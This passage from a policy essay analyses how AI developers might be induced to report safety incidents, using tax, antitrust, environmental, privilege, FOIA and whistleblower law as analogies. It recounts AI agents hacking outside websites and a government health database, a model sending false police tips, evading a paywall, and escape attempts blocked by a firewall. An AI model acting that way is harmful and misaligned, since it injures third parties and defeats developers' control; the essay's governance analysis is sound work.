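Information sharing is less effective when only some jurisdictions take part. Research by Johannesen and Zucman, cited by Langenmayr, found that when a tax haven signed an agreement to share information, evaders tended to move their money to another haven instead of bringing it home. The 2014 standard did better partly because about a hundred jurisdictions signed up, leaving evaders fewer places to move their money. If one group of AI overseers pooled its findings and another didn't, developers might similarly move their riskiest tests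 to places the second group oversaw.

Offering a discount for disclosure may also encourage tax evasion. In Langenmayr's model, people decide whether to hide money before they know how likely they are to get caught. Suppose someone owes 100 in tax and would pay 200 if caught. The chance of getting caught is normally 20 percent, but there is a one-in-four chance that a leak will raise it to 80 percent. Without a disclosure program, evasion costs 0.35 × 200 = 70 on average. With a program that costs 115 to use, including the paperwork, the evader can wait and confess only if the leak happens. Evasion still costs 40 on average if there is no leak, so the overall average falls to 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 115, or about 59, and some people who would have paid their taxes now evade them.

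Langenmayr tested this with the first American offshore disclosure program, which began in 2009. She compared American deposits in offshore banking centers with a combination of other countries' deposits that had moved similarly before the program. After it began, American deposits were higher than the comparison deposits, which Langenmayr takes as confirmation that the program increased evasion. Deposits are an indirect measure, since some offshore accounts are legal, and 2009 was an unusual year for banks. But the finding supports the earlier worry that credit for reporting an incident gives a developer less reason to prevent one.

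Langenmayr still thinks governments should offer these programs, because they save so much on investigations that revenue rises overall. If governments expect detection to become more likely, Langenmayr advises in the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), they should consider raising the fine for people who disclose. Kaplow and Shavell's rule supports the same advice. As AI overseers get better at finding incidents, they could give developers less credit for disclosing them.

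### Reporting to the wrong agency

Companies that break other US laws can also report themselves. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for all corporate crime except cartels, which stay under the older leniency program. The department promises not to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company still gives up its profits from the crime and compensates victims, according to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*.

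The promise generally applies only if the company discloses to the Justice Department's own criminal prosecutors. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the policy as saying that disclosures made only to federal regulators, state and local governments or civil enforcement agencies "generally do not qualify". Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) adds that good-faith disclosures to such bodies may still earn credit. Choosing the wrong criminal office within the department is largely no longer a problem, because a good-faith report to one office now counts even if another takes over the case.

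Suppose the developer in the invented case worries that its model's break-in at the parts supplier was a computer crime. It tells CISA on Monday, CISA tells the Justice Department on Wednesday, and the developer's lawyers call the department on Friday. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that the policy covers only misconduct that the department did not already know about. By telling CISA first, the developer may therefore have lost its claim to avoid prosecution. If prosecutors accept that it acted in good faith and it meets the other conditions, it can still get an agreement not to prosecute and 50 to 75 percent off the bottom of the fine range, unless the circumstances are especially bad.

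A careful lawyer would tell the developer to call the prosecutors first, or everyone on the same day. Either way, CISA, which could have helped close the security hole, may have to wait while the lawyers prepare. The policy has no equivalent of a summary application, which would let the developer reserve its credit with the department while it worked with CISA.

Subject to Inquiry (2025) notes that the Department of Justice also has no inherent authority to bind other federal, state or foreign regulators. The department can at least avoid adding to their penalties. Since 2018 its internal handbook has told prosecutors to coordinate with other authorities and consider what a company has already paid them for the same misconduct. The May 2025 policy for the department's Criminal Division, the model for the current one, refers to the same rule. The rule gives companies no enforceable rights,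 and prosecutors may consider how promptly a company disclosed.

Stacked penalties are unfair if each agency sets its fine as though it were the only one, but limiting them doesn't necessarily lead developers to disclose more. In the two-overseer model with full sharing, suppose B subtracts whatever A has charged from its own penalty of 40. A silent developer that gets caught then pays 40 in total instead of 50, and its expected loss falls from 18.5 to 14.8. A developer that discloses still pays 40, because A has waived its penalty and B has nothing to subtract, so the offset makes silence more attractive. It would encourage disclosure only if agencies reserved it for companies that came forward and also gave those companies credit for disclosing.

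### Confession without inspectors

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy of 1995 is one of the longest-running tests of whether companies will report their own violations when nobody is investigating them. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford) explains that the agency reduces or eliminates civil penalties for violations that a company finds through its own audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days.

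*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used data on which facilities used the policy and what regulators had recently done to them. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been through one of several kinds of enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. The threat of enforcement and the promise of immunity both seemed to matter, and the agency could not save much on inspections by offering leniency instead.

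*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached a different conclusion. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught in the same period, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. The comparison group may explain the difference, because companies that regulators have caught have probably had more inspections than the average company, which would hide any effect of inspections on disclosure. Short and Toffel's result is more convincing for this reason, though regulators may tend to inspect the kinds of facilities that would have disclosed anyway.

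The second study also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that companies tended to use it to disclose reporting violations, such as missing paperwork, rather than serious emissions or permit violations. A leniency program can therefore receive many disclosures that mostly concern minor violations, and an overseer of AI developers should expect the same unless it can find serious incidents itself.

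### A secret without partners

Cartel leniency is so powerful because cartel members race to confess, and most AI developers aren't in such a race. A glassmaker that stays silent faces a 30 percent chance of conviction, which rises to near certainty if its partner confesses to the authority. The developer in the earlier example, whose firewall blocked two escape attempts, has no partner that could report it, so overseers' chance of finding those attempts stays at about 4 percent whatever its competitors do.

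Some incidents involve more than one company. If a business gives an AI agent the passwords to its payment system and the agent steals from a third company, the business and the developer each know something about what went wrong. Either could report first and blame the other. An overseer that gave credit only to the first to report would probably hear about the incident sooner, but the account would be one-sided, and the overseer would need the other company's logs to check it.

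For most AI incidents, rewarding only the first reporter would do harm. If six developers' models all search old files for passwords, overseers want a report from each developer, but a developer that learned it was second might see no point in reporting. Kaplow and Shavell's rule would work better because it bases credit on how little an overseer already knew about that developer's own incident, so developers don't compete with each other.

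AI overseers could adopt the marker more easily. A developer could send a two-line notice on the day it finds a problem, keep its claim to credit, and file the full account three weeks later. This would reduce the problem of early reports that turn out to be wrong, because the first notice would contain so little. Summary applications could do the same across agencies. A developer could send a full report to one overseer and a short form to the others, and it would not have to guess which agency to call first, provided that the others agreed to honor the date.

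The lesson from tax is harder to apply. Tax authorities made it risky not to disclose by sharing records that banks already kept, and they announced well in advance when the sharing would begin. Cloud companies that rent computers to developers keep some comparable records, such as records of unusual traffic leaving a test network. Overseers could agree to share those records but not the developers' own reports. However, when a developer runs its tests in its own data center, no outside company keeps such records.

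## When reports reach courts and the public

An agency can promise not to punish a company that reports itself, and persuade other agencies to do the same. These promises don't bind the company's victims, its customers or a newspaper. They may still get the report by suing and demanding it as evidence, or by filing a public records request.

The two-overseer model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose overseer B may not punish a developer based on its own report, so the developer's expected loss is 4 if it discloses and 18.5 if it stays silent. Suppose also that private plaintiffs will win damages of *D* million dollars if they learn of the incident. If the developer stays silent, they learn of it only if an overseer does, which has a 37 percent chance, so the expected loss from silence becomes 18.5 + 0.37*D*. If plaintiffs can always get the report, the expected loss from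 disclosure becomes 4 + *D*. Silence is cheaper when *D* is more than about 23, even though every agency has kept its promise. If plaintiffs have to find the incident without the report, reporting does not help them, so the developer discloses however large the damages are.

### Showing an agency what the lawyers wrote

After a serious incident, a company often asks lawyers to investigate. Attorney-client privilege protects the lawyers' confidential advice but not the underlying facts, so in the invented case the supplier could still demand the server logs. But an overseer may also want the lawyers' memo, because it explains why the engineers gave the model network access and why nobody read the logs for a week.

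In 1978 a federal appeals court ruled in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* that a company could give privileged material to the Securities and Exchange Commission and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Lawyers call this *selective waiver*. The court feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate their own misconduct.

Almost every other federal appeals court that has considered the idea has rejected it. In *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012), Judge O'Scannlain cited nine that had done so, and his own court, which covers California, joined them. The case came out of a long fight over the rights to Superman. A lawyer who worked for Marc Toberoff, the business partner of the creators' heirs, took documents from Toberoff's files and sent them to D.C. Comics. Toberoff asked prosecutors to investigate. They subpoenaed the documents and promised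 in a letter not to share them outside government unless the law or a court required it. Toberoff gave them the documents, and D.C. Comics argued successfully that he could therefore no longer claim privilege.

O'Scannlain reasoned that the privilege exists to make people frank with their lawyers, so a rule encouraging them to be frank with the government would be a new privilege, which Congress had declined to create. He also thought the fear behind *Diversified* had proved unjustified, because companies kept hiring investigators and cooperating with the government without selective waiver. That is some evidence against a chilling effect, but courts can't easily tell how many memos companies withheld.

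Toberoff lost his privilege despite the prosecutors' letter and despite being the victim of the theft. The subpoena didn't preserve it either, because nobody had threatened to hold him in contempt. This could matter to developers now. The Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on October 14, according to an Axios report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A company that included its lawyers' memo in the reply to look cooperative would probably be giving it to future plaintiffs too. A California appeals court reached a similar result in 2004, ruling that the drug distributor McKesson had lost its privilege in a report it gave to federal investigators, despite a confidentiality agreement.

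A second protection, for documents that lawyers prepare with a lawsuit in mind, is harder to lose. A company generally loses it by showing the documents to an adversary or making it much more likely that an adversary will get them. A testing institute that can't sue anyone is less likely to count as an adversary than a prosecutor, so a developer has another reason to care who reads its report first.

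In 2006, Congress let banks give their supervisors privileged documents and keep the privilege against everyone else. Another provision lets federal bank supervisors pass these documents to other federal agencies without ending the privilege. Agencies can therefore share a document widely, and the bank can still withhold it from a customer who sues. But the protection depends on which agencies the statute lists, and Congress did not add the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which it created in 2010, until the end of 2012. AI developers have no equivalent law, since the 2015 cybersecurity sharing law preserves privilege only for technical information about attacks.

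### Public records

The best-known American ruling on voluntary safety reports concerns the confidential reports that INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, gives to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the exemption for confidential commercial information.

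Under a test from 1974, information qualified for that exemption if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information again, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), Judge Buckley, writing for seven of eleven judges, kept the test for information that companies must provide. For information they volunteer, he required only that it be of a kind the company would not customarily release to the public. The INPO reports met that standard.

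The court nearly collected direct evidence on the chilling effect. A year earlier, three of its judges had asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO, but the full court set that decision aside. Buckley wrote that it was "a matter of common sense" that releasing such reports would endanger the supply of them. He may well have been right, but the case does not show how many reports the NRC would have lost.

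Critical Mass objected that agencies and industries could now conspire to keep information secret by having companies volunteer what agencies could have demanded. It claimed that the NRC had already done this by dropping its plans for mandatory reporting in favor of INPO's voluntary system. Buckley answered that the act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, argued in dissent that a company could make a category of information confidential merely by withholding it long enough to show a custom, and that no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable.

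The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much individual stores took in from food stamps. The Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Legally required reports can therefore qualify on much the same terms as voluntary ones. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so a careful developer would ask a federal agency for one in writing.

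An AI incident report may still not qualify for the exemption, because the information has to be commercial. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington ruled that information is not commercial just because its release could affect a business. A report that a model sent the police a false tip could therefore embarrass its developer without being commercial. The exemption may also favor developers that tell the public nothing, because a developer that regularly publishes accounts of its incidents may find it harder to claim that it customarily keeps them private. It could still make that claim about the technical details.

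Exemptions from public-records laws, including the one in California's SB 53, only limit what officials must release on request. They generally don't stop a judge from ordering a company to produce its own copy of a report.

### Damages suits after a confession

In January 2008 Germany's cartel office fined three makers of decorative paper a total of €62 million. Pfleiderer, which had bought more than €60 million worth of the paper in three years, wanted to claim damages and asked for the office's whole file, including the leniency applications. The EU's highest court ruled in 2011 that European law did not forbid such access. National judges had to weigh the customer's claim against the need to protect leniency programs, case by case. A court in Bonn then refused Pfleiderer access to the confessions, but other companies considering whether to confess could not know how another judge would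 rule.

Austria let outsiders see the court file in a cartel case only if all the parties consented. In *Donau Chemie* (2013), the EU court rejected this rule because cartel members would rarely consent and their victims might have no other way to prove a claim. It also said that a court withholding a document to protect its country's leniency program would have to find that releasing that particular document posed an actual risk to the program, and that a general appeal to the value of leniency was not enough.

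A 2014 directive replaced this weighing with a fixed rule that national courts may never order anyone to disclose leniency statements. The rule does not cover documents that existed before the investigation, such as emails and price lists. Most other material that companies or officials prepare for the investigation becomes available once the case closes. Under the directive, a company with immunity is normally liable only to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers, while the other cartel members can be liable for all of the harm.

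A similar rule for AI would keep the developer's written account of the supplier break-in out of court, but the supplier could still demand the logs and the engineer's emails. It is hard to tell from the European experience whether such protection leads to more confessions. Leniency applications in OECD countries fell sharply after 2015, but the same directive had also made damages suits easier to win, for instance by treating a national authority's finding of a cartel as proof in that country's courts.

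### Hospitals and airlines

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives voluntary safety reports unusually strong protection. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a *patient safety organization*, an outside body that collects such reports and looks for patterns. The material is privileged in federal and state courts, and people who improperly disclose it can face fines. Criminal courts can get it only if a judge examines it privately and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

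The law does not cover the patient's medical record, anything the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system, or records that the hospital has to create for another authority. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017, the state's supreme court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* that a hospital could not withhold such records by sending them to a patient safety organization. State law already required hospitals to create those records.

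Under the hospital law, patients keep access to the required reports, while the voluntary analysis stays private. SB 53's records exemption may do the reverse, protecting required reports but not voluntary ones. A legislature that wants to hear about near misses would do better to copy the hospital law.

We don't know how much the privilege has increased candor. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that more than half of the general hospitals it studied worked with a patient safety organization, but a hospital that joins one may not tell it everything. The inspector general also found that uncertainty about the legal protection was one of the program's problems.

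Airlines have no such statute, and judges have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can obtain the reports that employees file in the Aviation Safety Action Program. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 and killed 159 people, a federal court in Florida recognized a qualified privilege for the reports, which plaintiffs could overcome by showing enough need. In 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. The federal court there refused to recognize the privilege and ordered the airline to produce its reports. The court noted that Congress had restricted the aviation regulator from releasing such reports but had not kept them out of lawsuits.

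The Lexington ruling did not end reporting, and airlines still forward employees' reports to NASA in large numbers. This offers only limited reassurance about lawsuits, because a pilot who writes a report is protected from punishment and the airline pays any damages. An AI developer that reports an incident would have to pay any damages itself, so it has more reason than a pilot to worry about a ruling like the one in Lexington.

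### The November 2026 complaint

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a court order stopping the five developers from building more advanced models. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices, and Bot Mutiny lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

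Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with a list of incidents. These allegations reached the public in different ways:

| Alleged event | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hack an outside platform in July | The victim, Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its models |
| An OpenAI agent tries to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library | Outside researchers |
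| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government health database | The Australian government |
| An Anthropic model sends a false report to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model gets around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data | Anthropic in general terms, then the press by name |
| Developers investigate thousands of similar events | The press |

The complaint cites news stories for the four incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, so its readers can't see how much some of those stories relied on information from the companies. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself disclosed the Philadelphia tip. The Georgia incident became public through both Anthropic and the press. Anthropic wrote in an October blog post that its model had worked around restrictions on data, sometimes on government websites. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state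 vote count data behind paywall* (2026), Axios then reported the Georgia incident and Anthropic confirmed it.

Outside parties disclosed most of OpenAI's incidents. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers found undisclosed attacks on the university and on Australian government sites. Australian officials disclosed the June health breach in September, and their prime minister said the government had not been told for almost three months. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI admitted it should have notified Australia sooner.

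Anthropic's openness about Philadelphia therefore gave the plaintiffs an allegation they might never have had. The police had the false tip but may not have been able to trace it to a model. But OpenAI's slowness did not keep its incidents out of the complaint. Google, Meta and SpaceX are also defendants, although all the incidents named in the opening involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer could reasonably conclude that disclosing one more incident has little effect on whether it gets sued, though it may affect how the case goes.

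Much of the rest of the opening consists of the companies' own statements about risk. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of advanced AI. It also cites Anthropic's stock offering filing, which warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks, so Anthropic could not simply have left such a warning out. None of these statements or incidents reached the opening of the complaint through a leaked confidential report to an overseer.

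If the case survives the companies' early objections, the plaintiffs can ask for what the developers told government agencies. Credit from an agency would not help the developers much, because the plaintiffs want development to stop.

Claims Journal reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight more states sued the company in October. Public promises to be careful also carry some legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a case in which AI users accuse four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

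### The case for openness

People who want reports kept out of court usually argue that if a privilege leads a developer to file a report it would otherwise not have written, the victim has lost nothing and an overseer may be able to prevent the next incident. This argument is strongest for near misses, which have no victims to compensate. It is much weaker for the supplier, which has lost data and needs to know whether the developer was careless. The two blocked escape attempts, which don't appear in the supplier's own logs, could be the best evidence that the developer ignored a warning.

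Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that regulators miss. After Brooke Melton died in a car crash in Georgia in 2010, her parents sued General Motors. Their lawyer's investigation found that the company had redesigned a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. Federal regulators had twice decided not to open an investigation into the cars. GM recalled about 2.6 million of them in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. A privilege covering only reports to the regulator would have left most of the lawyer's evidence available, but one covering everything the company wrote about the switch might have kept the defect hidden longer.

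Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the overseers. If outsiders had been able to see the data on close calls near Reagan National Airport, they might have pressed for a change before the 2025 collision. Critical Mass's complaint about the nuclear industry reflects the same worry, because the public cannot tell a regulator that gets candid reports and uses them well from one that has agreed to leave a company alone. Distrust is likely to be greater where the government has few binding rules. Because the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale, states and private groups have turned to the courts to force changes.

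An exemption from liability would take away the victim's claim, which goes much further than a privilege that keeps out one piece of evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption for AI companies in 2026. Congress could still decide the narrower question of whether plaintiffs should be able to use a company's own safety reports, since neither answer would exempt anyone from liability.

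A 1986 law on vaccine injuries tested the broader bargain. It sharply limited lawsuits, required doctors to report certain reactions, and created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates victims without requiring them to prove fault. But compliance with the reporting duty has been low, perhaps because doctors are busy or don't recognize reactions. Protection from lawsuits doesn't remove those obstacles. Similarly, an AI developer that never checks its logs wouldn't find the problems it should report, even if it couldn't be sued.

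## Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

When a developer leaves an incident out of its reports, its employees still know about it, and an outside evaluator may have seen the logs. Employees or the evaluator could tell an overseer. In the two-overseer model, this possibility increases the developer's expected loss from staying silent but does not change its loss from disclosing.

Overseers had about a 4 percent chance of finding the two escape attempts that the firewall blocked, so overseer B had to waive 95 percent of its penalty to get a report. Suppose ten employees know about the attempts and each has a 2 percent chance of telling an overseer. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18 percent, which raises the overall chance of discovery to about 22 percent. The developer's expected loss from staying silent then rises from about 2 to about 11, so B could get the report by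 waiving 73 percent of its penalty.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

There don't seem to be any studies of how often AI developers' employees report their employers, so the best evidence comes from accounting fraud and workplace safety. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. In a later version covering 216 cases, employees exposed 17 percent, the largest share of any group, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exposed 6.6 percent, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). In a 2007 working paper, Dyck and colleagues found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial rules, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud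 discovered only 35 percent of the cases.

Financial rewards made a large difference in how often employees exposed fraud. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep part of what the government recovers. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often use this law. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where such suits are rarely possible. The 2007 paper found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

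In 82 percent of the cases that named the employee who exposed the fraud, that employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. The study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees saw this happen to others and kept quiet.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to measuring that silence. They compared workplace safety complaints before and after states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from being fired. Complaints rose, which suggests that some workers had known about hazards and stayed quiet for fear of losing their pay. Unemployment benefits would mean little to an AI researcher who could lose valuable shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in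 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Companies also seem to behave better after an employee reports misconduct. Wilde (2017) studied companies whose employees had made whistleblowing allegations to the government, comparing them with similar companies. Signs of misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies, and the drop lasted at least two years. Some of them might have improved anyway, since employees are most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst.

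A study by Lee avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on when anybody complained. As Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes it, some states passed their own false claims laws that reward whistleblowers. If such a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, an employee who reported financial fraud there could collect a reward. Companies exposed this way became less likely to show signs of accounting fraud, and their audit fees fell by about 5 percent.

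Stubben and Welch (2020) looked at nearly two million reports that employees made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with one standard deviation more reports had about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 percent less in settlements. Few reports may therefore mean that employees don't trust the hotline. The result is only a correlation, and a well-run company would probably have both many reports and few lawsuits. Still, it gives an overseer a reason not to assume that a developer with many internal safety reports is the most dangerous one.

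### When one agency passes a tip to another

A tip often goes to an agency that can act on only part of it. An employee who loses their job after reporting suspected fraud can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the labor agency that handles retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA decides whether the company retaliated and sends the complaint to the SEC, which can investigate the suspected fraud. OSHA also sends the complaint to the employer, which has to answer it and so learns who complained.

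Someone who still has a job and wants to stay anonymous would do better to go straight to the SEC. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids the SEC from releasing information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity, except when it must give the evidence to a defendant in a public case. The SEC may share the tip with the Justice Department, other regulators and, for criminal investigations, state attorneys general. American agencies that receive the tip have the same duty of confidentiality, but foreign authorities only have to give whatever assurances the SEC considers appropriate.

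A company can often guess who reported it, even if agencies withhold the name. If only three people saw a log of blocked attempts and an agency then asks about that log, the company has three suspects. Each additional agency that receives the tip will ask its own questions, which may narrow the list. Agencies can make guessing harder by also requesting records that the tip doesn't mention, or by waiting until a routine inspection to ask.

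A whistleblower whose tip is forwarded to a second agency doesn't always get the protection against retaliation that comes with reporting to that agency directly. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Somers had told only his company's senior managers about suspected violations before it fired him, so the law did not protect him. The SEC's rules now also require the report to be in writing. An employee who complained only to OSHA might lack Dodd-Frank's protection even if OSHA had sent the complaint to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley would still apply, but it gives the employee only 180 days to complain and doesn't offer Dodd-Frank's double back pay.

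The SEC is more generous about rewards. If an employee reports to another federal agency first and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had received it on the earlier date. This resembles the marker in cartel cases. An AI law could apply the same rule to protection against retaliation, so that an employee who first reported to the wrong agency would still be protected.

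None of these rules helps an AI company's employee much unless the danger also involves a possible breach of securities law, such as a false statement to investors about safety tests.

### Protection in AI laws

California's SB 53 protects employees who report a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 itself. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not protect a contractor or a sales manager who saw evidence of a danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

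The Office of Emergency Services is missing from this list, although it collects companies' incident reports. An employee who wrote to it instead of the attorney general would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reporting suspected violations to any government agency, but the two blocked attempts probably weren't violations.

The attorney general may forward an employee's report, like a company's, to other parts of government. The employee should still be protected, because the protection depends on whom the employee told. But an employee who then answers questions from another state agency would be giving information to a recipient that SB 53 doesn't list. Officials must also consider certain risks before they forward a report, but the risk of exposing its source is not among them.

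The European AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the whistleblower's identity. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. If a national authority receives a report it has no power to handle, the directive requires it to send the report securely to the right authority and tell the whistleblower. Authorities generally need the whistleblower's consent to reveal their name, except where the law requires disclosure for investigations or court cases. These referral rules are better than SB 53's, but an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce them against an American employer.

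As of August 2026, Congress had several bills before it but had passed no whistleblower law written for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues consider Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, the strongest proposal. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law already uses this standard for government employees. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

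| Law or bill | Who gets protection | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who manage critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in limited cases |
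| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees; also contractors in the defense bill version | Substantial and specific dangers; violations of law | The company, federal agencies, Congress |

Federal AI legislation has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Three broader bills were under consideration by early December, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Employees in California would therefore keep SB 53's protection even if Congress passed one of them.

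None of the laws in the table clearly protects an employee for talking to an outside evaluator.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. The firings became public on October 1.

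OpenAI says it fired the three after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

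Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, and never in writing, that it fired him because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to monitors. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

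In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about less readable models to the press. They write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation during the work, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. They also fear that OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

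Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to fire someone who mishandles secrets, and an investigation with an outside evaluator gives employees many chances to mishandle them. OpenAI may also have legal reasons to say little about former employees. But if Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI punished an employee for how he dealt with an overseer the company had invited in. Even then, SB 53 might not have helped him, because METR is neither a federal authority nor the attorney general.

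The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on which account is true. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not what they did, may decide to tell METR only what a manager has approved in writing. The letter says former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but its writers have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the change. Whatever happened, OpenAI could reduce the fear by setting out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, as the letter asks.

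Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, as saying that he had received an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the company's board. OpenAI has said that it did not fire him for raising those concerns.

### What evaluators may pass on

An evaluator can learn things that no employee would dare to report, but it usually sees only what the developer chooses to show it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers typically grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

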